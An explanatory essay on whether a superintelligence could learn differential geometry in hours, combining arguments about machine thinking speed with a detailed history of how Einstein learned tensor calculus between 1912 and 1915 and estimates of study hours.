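# Could a superintelligence learn differential geometry in hours? Learning speed and the timing of transformative AI

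## The claim and what it means to learn a field

Differential geometry applies calculus to curved spaces. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2025), the mathematician Yang-Hui He traces geometry from land measurement and Euclid through nineteenth-century work on curved surfaces to the physics of Albert Einstein. Einstein needed differential geometry for general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity, and by the usual account he took years to learn it. One claim in the debate about artificial intelligence is that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, could learn the same subject in hours.

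The claim matters for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If a machine can learn any field in an afternoon, gaps in its training hardly matter, because a system that knows no virology may be good at it the next day. But every missing skill delays the machine if learning a new field takes months or requires a laboratory.

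### Versions of the claim

The claim that a superintelligence could learn in a few hours the differential geometry that took Einstein years has no known source in that exact wording. The closest published version is in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted that "general intelligence" means anything definite. Aaronson asked him to imagine a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within a few hours and general relativity a few days later. His arithmetic is sound, since the ten years from 1905 to 1915 would take a little under four days at that speed. Aaronson wanted an example that almost anyone would call superintelligent, and he allowed that one could consistently think it millennia away. The simulated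 Einstein would have to learn the geometry as one stage in discovering general relativity, so the claim about differential geometry is weaker than Aaronson's.

Examples like this involve two measures of time. Wall-clock time is time as an outside observer measures it. Subjective time is the time a human would need to do the same amount of thinking. The thinking speed-up is subjective time divided by wall-clock time. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives the example of a simulated brain that needs thirty subjective years to grow up and runs at ten times human speed, so it grows up in three years of wall-clock time.

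The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the general idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A "speed superintelligence" can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the short definition that Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* takes from the book. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the book's figures for an emulated brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are also roughly consistent. Five hours at ten thousand times human speed amount to between five and six years of continuous thought, and a thesis takes people about that many years, including time for sleep.

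In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, came closest to the claim about learning. He imagined a million fast, enlarged copies of the mathematician John von Neumann whose training happened to include nothing about cryptocurrency. They may have no answer when first asked about it, but after a day of reading up on the subject and all its prerequisites and playing with the code, they understand it better than the world's experts. Byrnes equates that day with months or years of subjective time, which implies a speed-up of very roughly a hundred to a thousand, much smaller than Bostrom's. In his scenario, the number of copies and the quality of their minds compensate for the smaller speed-up. He is describing a future design, and he expects that language models will never reach this level. On his account, such a system need not know much in advance because it is good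 at working out what it does not know.

Another version of the claim is based on hardware speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times a second. If doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a billion operations a second would do the work of a million spikes a second, ten thousand times a neuron's maximum rate. The page presents this as an illustration of what physics permits and does not predict what a faithful simulation of a neuron would need.

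None of these passages reports an experiment. The ones about learning assume a machine that gets at least as much from a book as a gifted person does, and then reduce the time it needs. Whether anyone can build such a machine is the harder part of the question, and switching speeds have no bearing on it.

### What differential geometry contains

Differential geometry is built on four concepts: manifold, metric, connection and curvature. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, so a fixed number of coordinates can label the points in any small region, whatever the overall shape. On the Earth's surface, for example, two numbers specify a place, and a flat street map works well enough even though the planet is round.

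Coordinates alone carry no distances. One degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north. A metric is the rule that turns small changes in the coordinates into lengths, point by point. On a sphere of radius R, with latitude λ and longitude φ in radians, the length ds of a small step satisfies

ds² = R² (dλ² + cos²λ dφ²)

and the factor cos²λ is what shrinks the east–west steps towards the poles.

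A connection is a rule for carrying an arrow from one point to a neighbouring point without turning it. This is trivial on a flat sheet, but a curved surface has no common background against which to compare directions, so geometers have to supply the rule. The connection also defines the straightest possible paths, called geodesics, which on a sphere are the great circles. In the geometry that Einstein used, the metric determines the connection.

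Curvature measures how much an arrow's direction changes when you carry it around a closed loop without turning it. For example, you could start on the equator with an arrow pointing north and carry it up to the pole, down the meridian a quarter of the way round the globe to the east, and back along the equator to the start. The arrow would then point east, ninety degrees from its original direction. On a flat sheet, its direction would not change.

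General relativity needs all four because of an old fact about falling: bodies fall alike, whatever their material. A path that is the same for every body looks like a property of the place, and Einstein treated it as one. Space and time together form a four-dimensional manifold, a freely falling body follows a geodesic of it, and matter determines the curvature through the equation

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

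where the left side is a combination of curvatures, the T on the right stands for the density and flow of energy and momentum, G without indices is Newton's constant of gravity and c is the speed of light. Newton's theory describes gravity with a single number at each point. The metric of spacetime has ten, and a physicist without differential geometry could not even write the equation down.

### Four levels of learning

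"Learning" this subject could mean several things, and the claim changes character with each of them.

The least demanding sense of learning a field is being able to recite its results on request, such as the definition of a connection or a theorem about curvature. A computer can copy a textbook in under a second and find any theorem in it, so this kind of learning takes far less than hours.

The next step is solving standard exercises, such as finding the curvature of a given metric. This means differentiating the metric to get the connection, differentiating again, and combining the terms. By hand, the calculation fills pages, and sign errors are easy to make. Computer algebra programs have done it for decades, and nobody thinks they understand geometry. A general learner that went from the definitions to solving such exercises reliably in a few hours would be impressive but not very surprising,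 since the textbook lays out the procedure.

Mastery of a field is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in it and to use it in other work. Unfamiliar problems come with no worked example to follow, so the learner has to see which tool applies, or notice that a question about something else is a question about geometry. Einstein needed this level of learning. *Einstein-Years* (2022), a physicist's reply to Aaronson, credits Einstein with the right background and temperament to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics. The claim about hours is interesting mainly at this level, and neither a copied textbook nor an algebra program is much evidence for or against it.

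The last part of learning a field is extending it. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, which smooths out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal. Grigori Perelman used it in 2002 and 2003 to prove the Poincaré conjecture, then about a century old. Both men had mastered the subject long before, and it still took the field twenty years to get from Hamilton's result to Perelman's. It would be very bold to predict that a machine would do such work within hours of opening its first textbook.

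Pinker's objections to Aaronson apply at this last level. He argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant speed-up helps little. If each added element multiplies the candidates by ten, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search by only three elements. Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein already has Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts through that space, and only then gets the extra speed. This is a fair answer, but *Einstein-Years* notes that the real Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the author knows, made no useful progress. Given more years, the same mind may just continue down the same path. The post grants that a simulated community of scientists, with new geniuses emerging over the years, would avoid this problem.

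A student of existing geometry does not face that search, because other people have already done it and written down the results. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay generally sceptical of very fast learning, allows for this. It argues that a mind has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. A textbook supplies a lot of that knowledge. So one can doubt Aaronson's figure of a few days for general relativity and still accept a few hours for the geometry.

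Researchers disagree about how far present systems have come. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that an Einstein in a data centre would have to ask questions that nobody has dared to ask, not just know all the answers. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2025) in the interview *How Far Are We From An AI Einstein?* that inventing general relativity from the physics of 1900 may be the very last thing language models manage. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians are still checking the proof. If it stands, it will be strong evidence about AI's ability to extend a field, but weak evidence about how fast AI can learn one, because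 Claude was not a beginner in number theory.

### Why a quick answer does not show quick learning

A current language model can give the curvature of a sphere in seconds, as can a professor who took a differential geometry course thirty years ago. Both learned the subject earlier. The model learned it during pretraining, the long first phase in which developers fit a model to a very large body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Lecture notes, textbooks and answered homework questions on differential geometry are all over the internet, and present models have been trained on a great many of them.

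After its initial training, a model can take in new material in two ways. With in-context learning, a user puts the material in the model's input, such as a chapter on a subject new to the model, and the model works from it without changing its parameters. Once the chapter leaves the input, the model loses what it gained. A weight update changes the parameters, so the new skill persists. People do something like a weight update all the time, mostly without losing what they knew before. Researchers call the machine equivalent continual learning, which means learning during use that accumulates without erasing earlier skills.

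A fair test of the claim would exclude the subject from the system's training data, give the system the books, and time how long it takes to learn to solve problems it could not have answered from that data. Differential geometry is a poor choice for this test because an experimenter would have to remove every geometry book, along with the texts on relativity, robotics and computer graphics that use the subject. An invented or very recent field would be easier to exclude.

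### What fixes the time

Four things determine how long such a learner would need. Aaronson and Bostrom imagine increasing only one of them, thinking speed, which sets how much subjective time the learner has in an hour.

Running more copies helps less than one might expect. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares ways of looking up a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. The guide adds that groups bring a variety of approaches but also have to spend effort on communication. Exercises are easier to divide among copies, but the rest of study is harder to divide because much of it is serial, with each step needing the result of the one before. A copy that starts at the chapter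 on curvature will not follow it without the chapter on connections, which in turn requires the one on metrics.

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of material or practice, and it can vary widely. Pinker notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on half a trillion words, which he puts at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. A learner with GPT-3's sample efficiency might think very fast and still fail to learn geometry from a shelf of books, because the books would contain too little material for it.

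Finally, a learner may have to wait for events in the outside world. Bostrom pictures a mind at ten thousand times human speed watching a teacup drop to the carpet over several hours. (A fall of one metre would take nearer an hour and a quarter.) Such a mind would also have to wait for a cell culture or a clinical trial, and Pinker concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, gives a similar list from the optimists' side. In the post that Raj reports, he says that what still keeps AI models from greatly surpassing people in every field is no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Learning differential geometry requires almost none of that, since a student can check a calculation with another calculation. General relativity also needed observations. Astronomers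 first measured the bending of starlight that it predicts during the solar eclipse of 1919, four years after Einstein had finished the equations.

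## What Einstein learned between 1912 and 1915, and how long it took

Einstein turned to the mathematics of curved spaces in the late summer of 1912 and presented the final equations of general relativity on 25 November 1915. Historians' almost line-by-line study of his letters and a notebook from 1912–13 suggests that he learned to use the mathematics within months, then spent most of the remaining time on a physical theory with the wrong equations. This doesn't fit well with the usual account, which treats all three years and three months as the time he needed to learn differential geometry.

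### What he already knew

Einstein had studied some differential geometry before 1912. From 1896 to 1900 he attended the Swiss polytechnic in Zurich, now called ETH, in a small class with Marcel Grossmann, who became a mathematician. The historian Tilman Sauer reconstructs their second-year timetable in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013). It included differential equations, the theory of invariants and a course on infinitesimal geometry by Carl Friedrich Geiser. Geiser taught Gauss's theory of surfaces, in which three functions of position, E, F and G, make up the metric of a curved surface. Einstein prepared for his examinations with Grossmann's careful lecture notes, and a joke in the margin of the Geiser notes is probably in Einstein's handwriting.

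He needed little of this over the next decade. In 1907 he had the idea that a uniform gravitational field is equivalent to constant acceleration, then left the problem alone until the summer of 1911. Early in 1912, in Prague, he published a theory of static gravitational fields in which a single function, the speed of light at each point, replaced Newton's potential. Learning geometry caused none of the delay up to this point, because he did not yet know he needed it.

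The single function could not describe rotation. Rewriting the formula for spacetime distances in rotating coordinates adds terms that mix space and time, so the general case needs a full metric. At some point in 1912, Einstein noticed the resemblance to Gauss's theory of surfaces.

### A few months with Grossmann

Einstein left Prague on 25 July 1912 and registered in Zurich on 10 August. Grossmann, by then a professor at the polytechnic, had helped bring him back. Grossmann was away at conferences for parts of August and September, so their work together probably got fully under way only in September. A classmate, Louis Kollros, recalled more than forty years later that Einstein had said, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!" On 29 October Einstein wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had never struggled so hard with anything, and that he had gained great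 respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had until then considered "pure luxury".

Einstein recalled in 1955 that he had asked Grossmann whether there were differential equations for the metric that keep their form in all coordinates. Physicists call such equations generally covariant. Grossmann found the tools in a 1901 article by the Italian mathematicians Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita on the "absolute differential calculus", now called tensor calculus. A tensor is an array of numbers at each point that changes by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. If all its entries are zero in one coordinate system, they are zero in every other, so an equation between tensors that holds in one system holds in all of them. The metric is a tensor, and the Riemann tensor, which measures curvature, is built from the metric and its first and second derivatives.

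The best evidence of how quickly Einstein learned this is the Zurich notebook, in which Sauer counts 57 pages of notes on gravitation. John D. Norton, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has published a commentary on these pages. Just after Einstein first wrote down the metric, he was asking beginner's questions, such as whether a simple expression built from it was invariant (it was not). He was also using older methods developed by the geometer Eugenio Beltrami.

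Further on, he derived from physics the equation for the energy and momentum of matter in a gravitational field. He was not sure the mathematical operation in it was valid in all coordinates, so he applied it to the metric, got zero as he should have, and wrote "Stimmt" ("correct"). He had worked out for himself a basic operation of tensor calculus.

Later in the notebook, Einstein wrote the formula for the Riemann tensor at the top of a page, with Grossmann's name beside it. He struggled with it at first and broke off one calculation, remarking that it was too involved. But a few pages later he was finding one way after another to extract possible laws of gravity from it. Norton (2007) writes of this stage in his course notes, *HPS 2534 General Relativity and Gravitation Fall 2007*, that Einstein "is getting pretty good at handling the Riemann tensor".

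Norton places the great transition in Einstein's thinking between the late summer of 1912 and early 1913. If that is right, Einstein went from beginner's questions to fluent calculation in about half a year at most. This is the only stage at which learning the mathematics clearly delayed him.

Comparing this with a student learning from a textbook requires care. Einstein had an expert, Grossmann, to find and select the material, and in 1916 he thanked Grossmann for sparing him the study of the mathematical literature. But no suitable textbook existed. Grossmann had to recognise that the metric belonged to the Italian calculus, and he extended that calculus to new kinds of tensor. Sauer thinks Grossmann may also have independently discovered a contracted form of the Riemann tensor, now called the Ricci tensor, which Ricci had published in 1904.

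There was also less to learn than there is now. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn 2004) points out that geometers did not yet have the general concept of a connection. Einstein had formulas for its components, the Christoffel symbols, but not the picture of an arrow carried from point to point. Grossmann deliberately left geometrical tools out of his exposition because he thought they added little. So in 1912 Einstein learned a way of calculating that covered only part of a modern course in differential geometry.

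### How he gave up the right equations

With these tools, Einstein looked for field equations describing how matter determines the metric. He wanted them to reproduce Newton's law for weak, static fields and to be consistent with the conservation of energy and momentum. He also wanted them to hold in accelerated and rotating frames, so that he could treat the forces felt there as gravity.

The natural candidate was the Ricci tensor, which has as many independent entries as the metric. When spacetime is nearly flat, the part with second derivatives is, up to a constant factor,

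Σₖ ( ∂²g_im/∂xₖ² + ∂²g_kk/∂x_i∂x_m − ∂²g_ik/∂xₖ∂x_m − ∂²g_km/∂xₖ∂x_i )

and the term ∂²g_im/∂xₖ² leads to Newton's law. Nothing in Newton's theory corresponds to the other three terms. Einstein noted that they "should vanish".

Physicists now remove such terms with a coordinate condition, a set of four equations that picks out convenient coordinates. The choice has no physical meaning, so they can choose differently for the next problem, just as a navigator and a surveyor may use different map projections of the same coast.

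Einstein first used what is now called the harmonic condition. It removed all three terms, and he wrote that the result was certain. However, conservation of energy and momentum seemed to require another condition, which historians call the Hertz condition because he later discussed it in a letter to Paul Hertz. Together, the two conditions imply that the trace of the weak-field metric, the sum of its diagonal entries, is constant. But Einstein was convinced that in a weak static field only the metric's time entry varies from place to place, which would make the trace vary too. He was mistaken, because in general relativity a mass also curves the space around it. According to Sauer, Einstein tried to fix the problem by adding a trace term, which gave him the weak-field form of the final equations of 1915, and then gave that up as well.

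His next attempt came even closer. On another page with Grossmann's name on it, he divided the Ricci tensor into two parts. Each part is a tensor under coordinate changes that leave four-dimensional volumes unchanged, and Einstein chose one of them as his "presumed gravitation tensor". With the Hertz condition it gave Newton's law, and it also satisfied conservation in the weak-field approximation. Einstein dropped it in the winter of 1912–13 but based his paper of 4 November 1915 on it, so historians call it the November tensor.

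The majority explanation starts from rotation. People on a carousel feel pulled outwards, and Einstein wanted to count that pull as a gravitational field. Empty, flat spacetime described in rotating coordinates therefore had to satisfy his equations with no matter present. The full November tensor passes this test, because it is zero in that case. The Hertz condition, though, requires that

Σ_κ ∂γ_κα/∂x_κ = 0

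where γ is the inverse of the metric, and in rotating coordinates this sum is not zero. It grows with distance from the axis, much as the centrifugal force does. This would not trouble a physicist today, who would use the condition for the comparison with Newton and drop it for the carousel.

Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue in Physics Today (2015) that Einstein made the condition a permanent part of the theory. He dropped the terms it eliminated and took the shortened equations as the fundamental law, but those equations fail on the carousel. Janssen and Renn call a condition used this way a coordinate restriction.

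Norton holds the minority view that Einstein understood the condition as a free choice of coordinates, as physicists do now. He infers this from the fact that Einstein labelled the expression a gravitation tensor before applying the condition. On this reading, Einstein gave up the equations because he treated coordinate systems as physically real. In *A Conjecture on Einstein, the Independent Reality of Spacetime Coordinate Systems* (2005), Norton attributes more than two years of lost time to this and one other fundamental error.

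Janssen and Renn seriously doubt that Einstein ever noticed the clash between the harmonic condition and his idea of a static field, a clash that was crucial to Norton's account. They concede that their account of 1915 is compatible with both views in the dispute about coordinate conditions, and take this as a sign of how hard the dispute is to settle. Weinstein (2019), in *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913*, compares four conjectures by different historians, considers the case unresolved and proposes a combination of her own.

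On any of these readings, Einstein could do the calculations but misunderstood their physical meaning. That may not have been only a problem of physics. Students now learn early that coordinates are just labels, and someone who misuses them has arguably not mastered differential geometry, if mastery includes using it in other work. But nobody in 1912 had built a theory of gravity on this mathematics, so Einstein had no worked example to learn from.

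### The Entwurf theory and the hole argument

By mid-May 1913, Einstein and Grossmann had finished a joint paper that historians call the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"). It contained nearly all the mathematics of general relativity, but not the right field equations. Einstein had stopped trying to derive field equations from the Riemann tensor and had instead constructed them from his physical requirements, using electromagnetism as a model. He and Grossmann knew that these equations kept their form under linear changes of coordinates, a very small class, but could not confirm this for any others.

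The theory also gave the wrong result for Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The *Entwurf* equations yield 18, according to a chapter title listed in the Mathematical Reviews (2023) review of a book by Janssen and Renn. Einstein knew the mathematics by now, but he lost the next two years because the misunderstandings described above had led him to choose the wrong candidate.

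In August 1913 Einstein found what looked like a proof that he had been right to give up general covariance. This "hole argument" concerns a region of spacetime with no matter in it, the hole. If a metric solves a set of generally covariant equations, one can relabel the points inside the hole without changing the labels outside. Different functions then describe the metric inside the hole, and they solve the equations in the new coordinates. Because the equations have the same form in all coordinates, these functions also solve them when treated as functions of the old coordinates. The same matter outside the hole therefore allows two different metrics inside it. Einstein concluded that with generally covariant equations, matter could not determine the gravitational field.

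The hole argument can be answered by denying that the two metrics describe different situations. They differ only in how events are labelled, and everything one could observe, such as whether two particles meet, is the same in both. Historians call this reply the point-coincidence argument. Giovanelli (2021), in *Nothing but Coincidences*, credits John Stachel with realising in the early 1980s that Einstein had devised it to escape the hole argument. Einstein did so only after he had published the final equations, when others pressed him about the hole argument.

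Einstein's hole argument belongs with his misreadings of what the mathematics meant. Historians used to think he had mistaken two descriptions of one metric for two metrics, but according to Janssen and Renn, Stachel showed that Einstein's most careful statement of the argument rules out that elementary mistake. Einstein made the argument about three months after the *Entwurf* was finished, so it cannot have caused the original decision, but it gave him a reason not to reconsider.

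Einstein also made plainer mathematical errors. In August 1913, he argued that conservation of energy and momentum limited his equations to linear changes of coordinates. The argument depended on treating a quantity as a tensor when it was not one, and he and Grossmann corrected this in their second paper, published in May 1914.

Another error lasted longer. In the autumn of 1914, after moving to Berlin that spring, Einstein completed a long review article claiming to show that general principles singled out the *Entwurf* equations. He derived them from a Lagrangian, a single function that yields all the equations of a theory, and he thought that one of his requirements allowed only one Lagrangian. In fact, every Lagrangian of the general type he was considering satisfies that requirement automatically.

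Levi-Civita, a co-inventor of tensor calculus, wrote to Einstein about the article early in 1915. He had looked at it because the physicist Max Abraham complained to him that the choice of Lagrangian was arbitrary. In letters from March to May, Levi-Civita contested several of Einstein's results, and Einstein did not give way. Janssen and Renn note that, oddly, the two men never discussed the claim of uniqueness in these letters. Einstein discovered that mistake for himself only in October.

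By then Einstein was defending his own research in technical detail against one of the leading experts. Researchers who know their tools well also make mistakes with them, so an imperfect grasp of the mathematics may not be to blame for this part of the delay.

### The return to the November tensor

Einstein lost confidence in the *Entwurf* equations in the autumn of 1915. In September he checked again whether flat spacetime in rotating coordinates satisfied them and found that it did not. His friend Michele Besso had warned him about this two years earlier, but he had ignored it. In October his argument that the equations were unique also failed. On 4 November he submitted a paper with equations based on the November tensor to the Prussian Academy, and he sent another on each of the next three Thursdays. One of these accounted for all 43 arcseconds per century of the unexplained motion of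 Mercury's perihelion. The last, on 25 November, added the trace term that completed the equations.

Historians disagree about how Einstein returned to the mathematics he had abandoned too soon. In the older account, which Norton has defended in most detail, he gave up on physical analogies and worked from the mathematics instead. Janssen and Renn think he kept working from physics. In the *Entwurf* theory he had defined the gravitational field as the rate of change of the metric, in analogy with the electric field. When he replaced that definition with the Christoffel symbols and kept the rest of his 1914 formalism, he obtained the November tensor. He called the old definition "a fateful prejudice" and the new one the key to the solution. The chapter *What Was Einstein's “Fateful Prejudice”?* suggests that his peculiar use of coordinates was an equally fateful prejudice.

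If Einstein simply went back to the mathematics, he might have saved most of the *Entwurf* years by trusting it in 1913. But if Janssen and Renn are right, he spent those years building a formalism he needed, so they were not all delay. Janssen and Renn admit that no conclusive evidence shows whether he redefined the field before or after returning to the Riemann tensor.

Einstein wrote to the mathematician David Hilbert on 18 November 1915 that finding generally covariant equations had been easy, and that he had considered the right ones with Grossmann three years earlier. The hard part, he wrote, had been seeing that they were a generalisation of Newton's law. This letter is probably the most direct evidence against the idea that he spent three years learning mathematics. It is not neutral, though, because Hilbert was competing with him to find the same equations, which gave Einstein good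 reason to mention how early he had been close to them.

Three weeks later he gave his friend Heinrich Zangger a slightly different explanation, writing that in 1912–13 he and Grossmann had lacked only "a few relations of a formal nature" to connect their formulas with known laws. He did not say which relations, but a good candidate is the contracted Bianchi identity, which relates derivatives of the curvature and holds for every metric. With this identity, conservation of energy and momentum follows from the field equations without any restriction on the coordinates. Sauer notes that it also gives physicists today a direct hint about what the equations should be. Had Einstein known it, he might have avoided some of his trouble with coordinates, so at least a little of the later delay probably came from mathematics he had not learned.

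### Two estimates

Einstein spent an estimated three to nine months learning the tools. The shorter figure runs from September 1912, when his work with Grossmann was fully under way, to the end of that year, when he may have been comfortable with the Riemann tensor. The longer one runs from his arrival in Zurich in August 1912 to the completion of the *Entwurf* in May 1913. Neither includes his course with Geiser or the hours Grossmann spent searching the literature for him. Einstein was also doing research throughout, so he spent less time than this on actual study. If learning the geometry includes understanding coordinates correctly, it took him more than three years.

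Building the theory took an estimated three to eight years. It took three years counting from the late summer of 1912, when Einstein adopted the metric, and eight counting from 1907, when he first connected gravity with acceleration, though he then set the problem aside for several years. The first months in Zurich count as time spent both learning the calculus and building the theory, because he learned the calculus by trying to build a theory with it. After May 1913 he spent another two and a half years getting from the wrong field equations to the right ones.

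## Thinking speed and copies: an estimate in hours

Einstein's three to nine months are hard to convert into hours of study, but some universities give the workload of their courses in hours. The University of Warwick's *MA4C0-15 Differential Geometry* is a ten-week course for fourth-year and postgraduate students that covers metrics, connections, curvature and several classical theorems. Warwick allots it 150 hours, with 30 for lectures, 9 for tutorials and 111 for private study. The University of Edinburgh's *Differential Geometry* comes to 100 hours, including 22 of lectures and 69 of directed and independent learning.

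These figures are conventions rather than measurements of how long students took. Aberystwyth University, which has a module covering differential manifolds, states that every ten credits carry a notional workload of 100 hours. The totals also exclude time spent on prerequisites. The University of Oxford's *C3.11 Riemannian Geometry (2025-26)* requires an earlier course on manifolds and builds on another about surfaces. Someone who starts without this background needs several times 150 hours, as does someone who wants mastery, which a two-hour exam tests only in part.

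For the course, its main prerequisites and plenty of practice on unfamiliar problems, 1,000 hours seems reasonable. A full-time academic year is usually 1,500 to 1,800 hours of work, according to PHDL's *ECTS Guideline*, an Austrian college's guide to the European credit system. At that rate, three to nine months of full-time study would be roughly 400 to 1,350 hours, so 1,000 also fits Einstein's case. A learner starting from school mathematics might need 6,000 hours, or three to four years full-time.

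### What a student does in those hours

Reading takes up little of the time students spend on a course. Adults read ordinary English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so a textbook of 100,000 words would take about seven hours at that pace. People read mathematics far more slowly because they keep stopping to work things out. Warwick describes private study as reviewing the lectures and working on set exercises. At Aberystwyth, students have 40 hours of lectures and tutorials, spend five hours on each of six worksheets, and have another 112 hours of private study.

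Research on expertise suggests that all this work builds up a large stock of mental representations, patterns that let experts recognise a kind of problem and know what to try. Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI, reviews that research and adopts this view in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper he first wrote in 2016. On this view, novices have to reason through every step, and still often do badly because they don't know which features matter.

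Practice builds these patterns only if learners find out whether each attempt was right. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which mathematicians and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who get much poorer feedback, did not. Geometry students can get good feedback by checking their own calculations.

Learners also differ in how well they use that feedback. Sotala describes a study of children learning musical instruments, in which some played a piece with far fewer errors the second time because they remembered where they had gone wrong. Slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or had forgotten them by the next attempt. Children who already played another instrument learned faster, perhaps because they no longer had to think about reading the notes. Similarly, a student of tensor calculus who still has to work out which index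 to sum over has little attention left for the geometry.

People also forget, so someone who learned about connections in October may have to review them in December before the chapter on curvature makes sense. Machines can also lose what they have learned, when their notes no longer fit in the input or a weight update overwrites an old skill.

Sotala thinks AI could improve on much of this, with a larger working memory and better detection of its own errors. He adds that enlarging working memory would take more than extra memory chips, since in humans it may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. AI could also keep up the most tiring kinds of study. Chess players improve most by predicting a grandmaster's next move and then looking for what they missed, but they can do this only for limited periods. A geometry student can do the same with a proof by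 covering the next line. At four good hours a day, 1,000 hours take 250 days. A machine that studied round the clock at the student's speed would finish in just under six weeks.

How far learning speed could rise above the human level is an open question, as Sotala says. He expects sharply diminishing returns at some point but sees no obvious reason for them to start at the human level, which depends on things like the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs. His conclusion that an AI might go from modest to dominant in days or weeks is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on his finding no practical lower limit on the time rather than on an estimate of how long it would take.

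Sotala does give one numerical comparison, a twentyfold advantage in learning speed for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had been a professional since 1995. This comparison counts only calendar time. AlphaGo played far more games in its year than Lee could in a lifetime, so it was much less sample-efficient.

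### Why switching speed does not fix thinking speed

The largest claims about machine speed are based on hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a 10,000-fold speed-up, allowing a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike. At that rate, 1,000 hours of study would take six minutes.

In the simplest model on the same page, every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits determine which ones fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed but could not learn, because its rules never change, and this is a serious gap if the goal is to speed up learning. The thousand operations also cover only the signal that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The page says it would be surprising if that computation needed well over a thousand steps in series, but that there is no known scientific consensus on how many transistors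 it takes.

Present systems show that fast switches do not guarantee fast thought, since each step of thought can take many operations. A language model generates text one token at a time, as *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes a forward pass, which is one run of the calculation through all the model's layers.

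*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how long a forward pass takes. On a graphics processor, a matrix multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently takes at least about 100 microseconds. A typical model might have a hundred layers with two such multiplications each, and the multiplications must run one after another. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. A chip running at two billion cycles a second goes through 40 million cycles in that time.

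Moving data can take longer than calculating with it. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Hardware* describes the hardware of late 2026. It lists about 0.1 gigabytes of fast memory on a processor, and a larger memory next to it that holds tens to hundreds of gigabytes but delivers at most 8 terabytes a second. Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters, and a single chip has to fetch all of them for each token. Fetching them takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 80 tokens a second for any one line of thought, even with faster transistors.

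Developers can divide the parameters among many chips that fetch their shares simultaneously, but the chips then have to exchange results during every pass. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies network latency, the delay before a message arrives, as a critical bottleneck for fast output. Without this latency, each doubling of the cost per token would quadruple the speed.

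Engineers can probably relax these limits considerably. *LLMs can be faster* argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and points to specialised chips that already run models very quickly. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* expects that fairly easy improvements will let clusters of graphics processors run hundreds or thousands of forward passes a second.

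*Inference Speed Lab*, a demonstration page, uses 55 tokens a second for a frontier reasoning model and 981 for hardware of the type that the chip company Cerebras sells. These are settings in a timing model, not measurements, and actual rates vary with the model, the provider and the load. As a rough comparison with people, the slower rate is about 2,500 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as silent reading and sixteen times as fast as speech, which is about 150 words a minute. The faster rate is about 44,000 words a minute, over 180 times as fast as reading and nearly 300 times as fast as speech.

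But words per minute are a poor measure of thought. It would be better to time a model on work that takes a student a known number of hours, such as one of the five-hour worksheets at Aberystwyth. If the model finishes the worksheet in 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes half an hour at 55 tokens a second, which is ten times faster than the student. At 981 tokens a second it takes less than two minutes, which is about 175 times faster. If it makes so many false starts that it uses a million tokens, it takes five hours at 55 tokens a second, the same as the student.

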